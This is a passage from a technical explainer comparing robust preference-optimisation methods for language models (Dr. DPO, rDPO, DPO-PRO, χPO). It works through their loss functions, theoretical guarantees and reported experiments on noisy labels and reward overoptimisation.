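| Win rate, 0% | 54.4% | 52.2% | 56.7% |
| Win rate, 40% | 49.0% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

The middle method, rDPO, is a direct correction for flips, which *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) treats as a separate line of work from distributional robustness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

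[(1 − ε) · (loss with the label as given) − ε · (loss with the label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

The noise-corrected DPO loss, averaged over random label flips at rate ε, equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. But it requires an estimate of ε and is undefined at ε = 0.5, where the labels contain no information.

Dr. DPO is the most accurate of the three at every flip rate. It leads DPO by 2.6 points with no added flips and by 3.6 points at a 40% flip rate, so much of its lead has little to do with the added flips. Wu and colleagues take the 2.6-point lead as a sign that the original dataset contains wrong labels, and note that rDPO's developers also got better results on it by assuming a 10% flip rate. That is plausible, but Dr. DPO's loss function could also suit this dataset better for other reasons.

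Dr. DPO's win rate rises by five points when 40% of the labels are flipped, even though its accuracy falls by more than seven points. In a second set of evaluations at a temperature of 0.7, the win rate rises less, from 53.6% to 56.7%. Corrupting the labels should not improve the responses, so the win rate probably measures something besides agreement with the true preferences. The win rate may rise because the flipped labels keep the model from overfitting.

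With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32, so its improvement does not come from moving further away. The best temperature β′ fell as the flip rate rose, which makes sense for a favourable-case method because a lower β′ discounts contradictory pairs more heavily.

### A chi-squared ball around each label

DPO-PRO is the label-only method of Kim and colleagues described earlier, with a chi-squared ball around q, the estimated probability that annotators prefer the first response. Every pair keeps its weight, so a wrong label cannot gain weight at the expense of other pairs. The worst case has a closed form:

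p̂ = max{0, q − √(ρq(1 − q))} if the model favours the first response;

p̂ = min{1, q + √(ρq(1 − q))} if it favours the second.

Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss with p̂ in place of q. The loss for one label minus the loss for the other is just the margin t, so, except where the clipping at 0 or 1 applies, the robust loss is

DPO loss + √(ρq(1 − q)) · |t|.

This term penalizes large, confident margins, most heavily where annotators disagree. With ρ = 0.1, its coefficient is 0.158 when they are evenly split, 0.095 when q is 0.9, and zero when the label is certain.

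A KL ball would have almost the same effect. With only two outcomes, a ball around q is an interval, so the chi-squared and KL sets can differ only in width. The table compares them at matched radii and gives the margin that a fully flexible model would learn.

| q | Margin under DPO | Lowest p, chi-squared, ρ = 0.1 | Margin | Lowest p, KL, ρ = 0.05 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.445 | 0 | 0.443 | 0 |
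| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.555 | 0.22 | 0.550 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.805 | 1.42 | 0.793 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.959 | 3.14 | 0.945 | 2.84 |

At q = 0.7, both sets cut the margin by about three quarters, so the choice between them hardly matters. The difference between the sets grows as q approaches 1, but a slightly different radius would remove it. Kim and colleagues chose chi-squared because it has a closed form, but they note that the KL version needs only a one-dimensional numerical search.

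DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO on hard labels, so it would have made no difference in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where every label was a definite choice. If each label were softened from 1 to 0.95, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 would stop the margin on a wrong label at about 2 in the wrong direction, which would limit the damage without correcting the error. Wu and colleagues also tested cDPO, which softens labels in this way but has no ambiguity set, and it barely improved on DPO's accuracy (58.7% against 58.5% with 30% of labels flipped).

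The Wasserstein ball in *TPO* limits the margin to 2.2 at a radius of 0.1, even when the label is definite. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* puts a total-variation ball around rankings of several responses, and this gives the same limit when there are only two responses.

### DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by fine-tuning Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback, a collection of 60,000 preference pairs. A reward model, Eurus 7B, supplied the true preferences, and α is again the rate at which they are reversed in the training data. The table shows how often the tuned model's response beat the preferred response in the dataset, first according to Eurus 7B and then GPT-4o-mini.

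| Method | Reward model, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

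With no noise, the reward model ranks DPO-PRO with the smallest radius first, but GPT-4o-mini ranks it below both Dr. DPO and DPO. At α = 0.3, both judges rank Dr. DPO first, DPO second, and all three versions of DPO-PRO lower. At α = 0.6, both rank every version of DPO-PRO above the other two methods.

The paper's text says that DPO-PRO does best on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but its results at α = 0.3 contradict this. A later version, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that the method does slightly worse there.

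The formula for p̂ explains this pattern. Mixing in reversed preferences moves every q towards one half, and past it once α exceeds 0.5. At α = 0.3, a true preference of 90% becomes 66%. The correct margin is 2.20, but DPO learns 0.66 from the noisy preference. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 learns only 0.04, because it discards most of a preference that still favoured the correct response.

At α = 0.6, the same preference becomes 42%, and DPO trains the model to favour the wrong response. Every q now lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and with ρ = 0.1 the ball around each q contains an even split. The best margin is then zero on every pair, so an ideal DPO-PRO run would leave the reference model unchanged. The average rewards are consistent with this. The models trained with the two larger radii score almost the same (499.6 and 499.4, against 400.4 for DPO), as they would if neither had moved much from the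 reference model.

A win at α = 0.6 therefore shows that learning very little is better than learning from labels that are mostly reversed. A developer who knew that most labels were reversed would do better still by swapping them all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. Kim and colleagues tested no rates in that range, and at 30%, the closest rate they tested above it, DPO-PRO did worse than ordinary DPO.

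The Dr. DPO row may also not measure the original Dr. DPO. In their appendix, Kim and colleagues write its loss with a positive exponent, which would make it a true worst-case KL method that raises the weight of high-loss pairs. Its lead at α = 0.3 looks more like what the original Dr. DPO would produce, but confirming which version they ran would require their code.

### The public-health task

The second test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can make 210 live calls a week to a group of 2,100 mothers. A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into a reward function, which a planning algorithm uses to decide whom to call. Kim and colleagues collected preferences by having GPT-4o-mini compare the results of each pair of reward functions ten times, giving each pair a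 graded label. The dataset has 9,500 pairs but only 190 instructions.

The fine-tuning experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ρ = 0.1. Without added noise, plain DPO had the highest win rate at 55.0%, compared with 40.0% for Dr. DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With noise at α = 0.3, the order reversed, with DPO-PRO at 63.9%, Dr. DPO at 54.8% and plain DPO at 45.0%.

DPO-PRO's win rate rose by almost 29 points when the labels got worse. A defence against noise should at best reduce the harm that wrong labels do, so this rise needs another explanation before it can count as evidence of robustness.

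The later version repeated the task with Phi-3-mini and scored the resulting call schedules with reward functions written by people. Without noise, DPO no longer came out ahead, scoring 5,465 while DPO-PRO scored between 5,531 and 5,797, depending on the radius. But every fine-tuned method scored higher with noise at α = 0.3 than without it, including DPO, which scored 5,707. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels were already very noisy, and that the added noise kept the models from fitting accidental patterns in a small dataset.

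In sample outputs for a request to favour midday calls, the DPO model trained on noisy labels gave its highest reward to the 10:30–12:30 slot and a lower one to 12:30–3:00. The DPO-PRO model rewarded only the 12:30–3:00 slot.

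## Is a chi-squared or KL penalty on the model the same thing?

An ambiguity set reweights the training data and a penalty on the model does not, but results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces χPO, which puts a chi-squared penalty on the model, and proves that it resists overoptimisation. The paper can look like evidence for chi-squared ambiguity sets because it compares the same two divergences and claims robustness.

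### The best model under each penalty

Fix a prompt and write w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for how much more likely tuning makes the response y. These ratios average one under the reference model, which can be written E_ref[w] = 1. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best model is the one behind DPO:

KL penalty: w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

With the penalty β·E_ref[(w − 1)²], raising w(y) slightly gains r(y) and costs 2β(w(y) − 1). At the optimum, the gain minus the cost is the same for every response that keeps some probability, which gives

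chi-squared penalty: w(y) = (1 + (r(y) − c)/(2β))₊.

The constant c makes the ratios average to one. It equals the mean reward under the reference model if no response's probability drops to zero. The tuned model's probabilities grow exponentially with the reward under KL and linearly under chi-squared, just as the worst-case weights on data grow with the loss.

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a score of 1 to a response with a reference probability of 0.001, and gives 0 to every other response. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets tuning multiply the odds of the bad response by e^10, or about 22,000, so its probability rises to 0.96. Under the chi-squared penalty, w is 1 + 0.999/0.2, or about 6, and the probability rises only to 0.006. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of ½ in the chi-squared divergence, which would make it 0.011.)

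However, penalties of equal strength do not constrain the model equally. The KL-penalised model has a KL divergence of 6.4 from the reference, and the chi-squared-penalised model only 0.006. A KL penalty of strength 0.557 would also hold the bad response at 0.6%, but it would constrain the model more on other prompts than the chi-squared penalty does. The last column of the table shows a second prompt, where a response with a reference probability of 50% correctly scores 1 and the rest score 0.

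| Penalty | Strength β | Rare response, wrongly scored 1 | Common response, correctly scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 95.7% | over 99.9% |
| KL | 0.557 | 0.6% | 85.8% |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 0.6% | 100% |
| χPO's mixed penalty | 0.1 | 0.9% | over 99.9% |

For a given reward gap, the KL penalty lets the odds of a response grow by the same factor however rare the response is. The chi-squared penalty limits the ratio w to about 6. This leaves enough room for a response that starts at 50%, but a response that starts at 0.1% can reach only about 0.6%.

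### How χPO changes the DPO loss

DPO works because the tuned model's probabilities reveal the reward. A pure chi-squared penalty breaks this, since it can cut a response's probability to zero, and any sufficiently low reward would have done the same. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. In the convention used here, their mixed penalty is β(½·chi-squared + KL), and the reward becomes

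r(x, y) = β(w + log w) + Z(x).

The term Z(x) again cancels between two responses to the same prompt. With φ(w) = w + log w, the χPO loss is

L_χPO = −E[ log σ( clip( β·φ(w(y_w)) − β·φ(w(y_l)) ) ) ].

The clip keeps the margin between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. The only other change from DPO is that the loss adds w to log w.

That extra term restrains increases in a response's probability far more than decreases. Ignoring the clip, a margin of 4.6 at β = 0.1 requires a difference of 46 in φ. To reach it only by making the preferred response more likely, DPO must multiply that response's probability by about 10²⁰, and χPO by only 43. The two methods need almost the same change if the difference comes from making the rejected response less likely, because log w dominates when w is small.

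### What the coverage guarantee says

Chi-squared has a special role here because it bounds how much an error in the reward can grow as the model moves. Let e(y) be the error in the fitted reward and ε its root mean square under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|e| = E_ref[w|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²])·ε = √(1 + chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref)·ε.

The error therefore exceeds a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence by at most ε + ε²/(2β), however far the model moves. A KL penalty gives no such bound. When a response's share rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, as in the earlier example, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but an error confined to that response can have an effect ten times its root mean square.

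Huang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the true reward J. Let C be 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of a comparison model π* from the reference model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the χPO model π̂ satisfies, up to constants,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + βC + V²·e^(4R)·log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate models, and V bounds the margins those models can produce. A large β keeps the model too close to the reference model (the second term), while a small β lets it exploit errors in the reward (the third term).

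The bound holds for every π* at once and depends only on how well the reference model covers that π*. Reinforcement-learning theorists call this single-policy concentrability. For a model that always gives one response with reference probability p, C is 1/p. χPO should therefore compete with a model that always gives a good response common under the reference model, even if the data contain almost nothing about rare responses. Known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered model in the class.

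The guarantee holds only if the reference model generated the training pairs, so it does not strictly apply to a preference dataset taken from elsewhere. The factor e^(2R), which Huang and colleagues regard as an unavoidable feature of the Bradley–Terry model, grows quickly, from 7.4 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. The best β depends on C, which the developer does not know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n removes the need to know C, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C.

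The weight on the KL part hardly matters for the theory, since the same guarantee holds if γ log w replaces log w for any 0 < γ ≤ 1. The guarantee does depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

### Why no single KL strength works in the lower bound

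Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which KL-based methods do badly at every β. It starts with one prompt and four possible responses:

- a common response with reference probability ½ and true reward ½;
- two rare responses, each with reference probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0;
- a filler response with the remaining probability and reward 0.

Training selects either the true reward function or one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses. For large n, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. Both reward functions fit these datasets equally well, so training may select the wrong one.

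With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalised model then gives the bad rare response 96% of the time, and the common response falls from 50% to 4%. Every response in the dataset has become less likely, as researchers have also observed when running DPO. With the mixed penalty and β = 1/√n, or 0.032, the model gives the common response 99.2% of the time and the bad one 0.8%.

A stronger KL penalty would mostly fix the problem on this prompt. At β = 0.14, the common response gets 94% of the probability. The lower bound therefore needs a second prompt, on which increasing β makes the result worse. On that prompt, a response with reference probability ½ is better than the rest by only log 2/(2 log n), about 0.05 for n = 1,000. At β = 1/(2 log n), the bad response still gets about half the probability on the first prompt, and the better response gets only two thirds on the second, for any n.

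As a result, the KL-based method's loss in reward shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32. The lower bound for KL also applies to a variant of DPO that adds a supervised fine-tuning term. But it comes from a worst case built around two candidate reward functions, and it does not show how often real preference data contain such a conflict.

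### The summarisation experiments

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of posts with short summaries. They fine-tuned Pythia 1B on 92,900 preference pairs. They then used GPT-4o to compare the model's summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives average win rates over three runs, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
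| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO and DPO are practically tied at the standard DPO setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch. χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker, which makes it easier to use, since a poor choice of β does less damage. But the two methods were not compared at equal constraints, because at the same β the χPO model stayed much closer to the reference model than the DPO model did.

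The runs also provide less evidence about chi-squared than the table suggests. Large ratios sometimes made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues replaced w in the link function with w^α and searched over α = ¼ and α = 1, of which only α = 1 is chi-squared. Their settings list α as 1.25 or 2.00, which probably means 1 + α. If so, only one of the six χPO results, at β = 0.05 and two epochs, used the chi-squared link. DPO had no corresponding extra parameters to tune.

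Four of the other five used w^(1/4) + 0.1·log w. This function rises less than DPO's log w until a response has become about 6,000 times more likely. It would let the probability of the wrongly scored response rise to nearly 100%, higher than under KL. It restrains the model only at the much larger ratios that long training or a very small β can produce. The experiments therefore support penalties that grow as some power of the ratio, but provide little direct evidence for the chi-squared penalty itself.

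### KL penalties with pessimistic rewards

Another remedy, known as pessimism, keeps the KL penalty but lowers the reward estimate where it is uncertain. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract an uncertainty bonus from the fitted reward, so that with high probability the result never exceeds the true reward. With a finite list of responses, the bonus is proportional to 1/√(n·π_ref(y)), so it is larger for rarer responses. In the four-response example with large n, subtracting it would bring the estimated rewards of both rare responses below that of the common one, and a weak KL penalty would then do no harm.

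They prove that a KL penalty with pessimism needs on the order of D·log N/(βε) examples to come within ε of the best penalised objective, where N measures the size of the reward class and D how well the data cover the best model. Their lower bound for the KL penalty contains a related coverage factor, so no method can avoid it in general. A chi-squared penalty needs only on the order of log N/(βε) examples, without pessimism or any coverage factor. In their simulations, changing the reference model's coverage shifted the error under KL but barely affected it under chi-squared.

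This does not mean that a chi-squared penalty finds good responses without data. Zhao and colleagues measure success by the reward minus the penalty, whereas Huang and colleagues measure it by the true reward alone. Suppose the response with reference probability 0.001 has a true reward of 1, matching its score. The best chi-squared-penalised model at β = 0.1 still produces it only 0.6% of the time, so a method can come close to that target with almost no information about the response. The best KL-penalised model produces it 96% of the time, so a method needs information about the response to come close.

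Later work builds on the pessimistic approach. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes pessimism as provably beneficial under a KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains a similar result with the two distributions in the KL penalty swapped. It also notes that existing fast guarantees for the usual KL penalty without pessimism require either data that cover every candidate model or a sample size that can grow exponentially in 1/β.

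Pessimism is not always necessary, though. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) studies KL-penalized two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and gets sharp guarantees from plain least-squares estimates. The guarantees require the data to cover each player's possible deviations while the other plays the equilibrium strategy.

Huang and colleagues see computing the uncertainty bonus for language models as perhaps the greatest barrier to using pessimism in practice. χPO is appealing because its penalty has a similar effect without a separate uncertainty estimate.

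### A penalty on the model is robustness to wrong rewards

The penalties do have an exact connection to robust optimisation, but the ambiguity set it involves contains reward functions instead of data distributions. Let δ(y) be the amount by which the fitted reward overstates the truth, so that the true reward is r − δ. Consider every δ that satisfies

E_ref[exp(δ/β)] ≤ 1.

For any such δ and any model π, Jensen's inequality gives

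E_π[δ]/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(exp(δ/β)/w)] ≤ log E_ref[exp(δ/β)] ≤ 0.

The expected overstatement E_π[δ] is therefore at most β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). Choosing δ = β log w makes the two equal, so

E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over δ in the set of E_π[r − δ].

Maximising the KL-penalised reward is the same as maximising the worst-case reward over this set. The chi-squared penalty has the same property, with Cauchy–Schwarz in place of Jensen and the set

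E_ref[δ] + Var_ref(δ)/(4β) ≤ 0.

Zhao and colleagues use the convex conjugate behind this duality in their own chi-squared proof.

The two sets differ most on rare responses. For a model that always gives a response with reference probability p, the worst case lowers the reward by β·log(1/p) under KL and by β(1/p − 1) under chi-squared. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the reductions are 0.69 and 99.9. The KL reduction is too small to cancel a false score of 1, so the KL-penalised model adopts the bad response.

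Sampling error in a response's reward scales roughly as 1/√(np), where n is the number of samples and p is the response's probability. If a response is 100 times rarer, the error is about ten times larger. For the same change in rarity, the KL allowance grows by only 0.46 at β = 0.1, while the chi-squared allowance grows about a hundredfold.

### Does DPO already contain KL robustness?

Wu and colleagues claim that it does. Before introducing Dr. DPO, they consider the problem

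maximise over π: E_π[r], subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ η,

and describe it as optimising against the worst-case noise around the reference model. Solving it gives the DPO reward formula, with β as the multiplier on the constraint, and they conclude that DPO is a form of DRO.

The algebra is correct, but the problem has no adversary. The distribution that varies inside the ball is the model, and the developer chooses the model with the highest reward. An adversary would choose the one with the lowest. Dr. DPO's loss on preference pairs also takes a best case instead of a worst case.

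Their formula linking β to the radius, β = √(Var_ref(r)/(2η)), is the small-radius approximation from the KL expansion. For the wrongly scored response at β = 0.1, it gives a radius of 0.05, but the model's actual KL divergence is 6.4.

Wu and colleagues support the claim with experiments in which they degraded the supervised fine-tuning data and left the preference data unchanged. On film reviews, when all of the added data were low-quality, β = 0.01 worked better than β = 0.1. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, the best β fell as they added more rejected responses to the supervised data. A simpler explanation is that a lower β lets the model move further from a poor reference model, which helps when the preference data are a better guide. When they instead flipped 40% of the preference labels, lowering β did not restore the performance DPO had with clean labels.

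The duality above shows that DPO's underlying objective is, in a sense, robust to errors in the reward. A larger β enlarges the set of errors it guards against, which is the opposite of β's effect in Wu and colleagues' account. This robustness does not extend to changes in the mix of prompts or annotators, because DPO still gives every training pair the same weight.

### What carries over to ambiguity sets on the data

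The formulas have the same shape for the model as for the data, and in both cases chi-squared limits very large ratios more tightly than KL, but this limit matters much less for data. A reference model gives some probability to almost any text, so tuning can make a response many thousands of times more likely. On the wrongly scored response, the ratio was 957 under KL and 6 under chi-squared. In the earlier batch of 256 responses, the largest weights at matched radii were only about 9 under KL and 6 under chi-squared.

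The bound on how reward errors grow also holds when a shifted data distribution Q replaces the tuned model. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the training population, its average error under any Q in a chi-squared ball of radius ρ is at most √(1 + ρ)·ε. This is 1.05ε at a radius of 0.1 and about 3.2ε at a radius of 9, which is large enough to include the all-Spanish distribution in the earlier example. But the bound applies equally to a reward model trained in the ordinary way, so it is not a reason to train with a chi-squared set.

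χPO's coverage guarantee, the lower bound against KL and the summarisation results do not carry over. The guarantee assumes that the prompts and the true reward function are the same in training and in use, which rules out both the Spanish-speaking users and a preference shift. The lower bound concerns responses that the data do not cover, and no reweighting of the data can add them.

An ambiguity set on the data and a penalty on the model can even work against each other. Suppose good answers to Spanish prompts have a reward advantage of 1 but a probability of only 0.001 under the reference model. The ambiguity set can give the Spanish pairs more weight, but the optimal model under χPO's penalty at β = 0.1 still gives good answers only 0.9% of the time.
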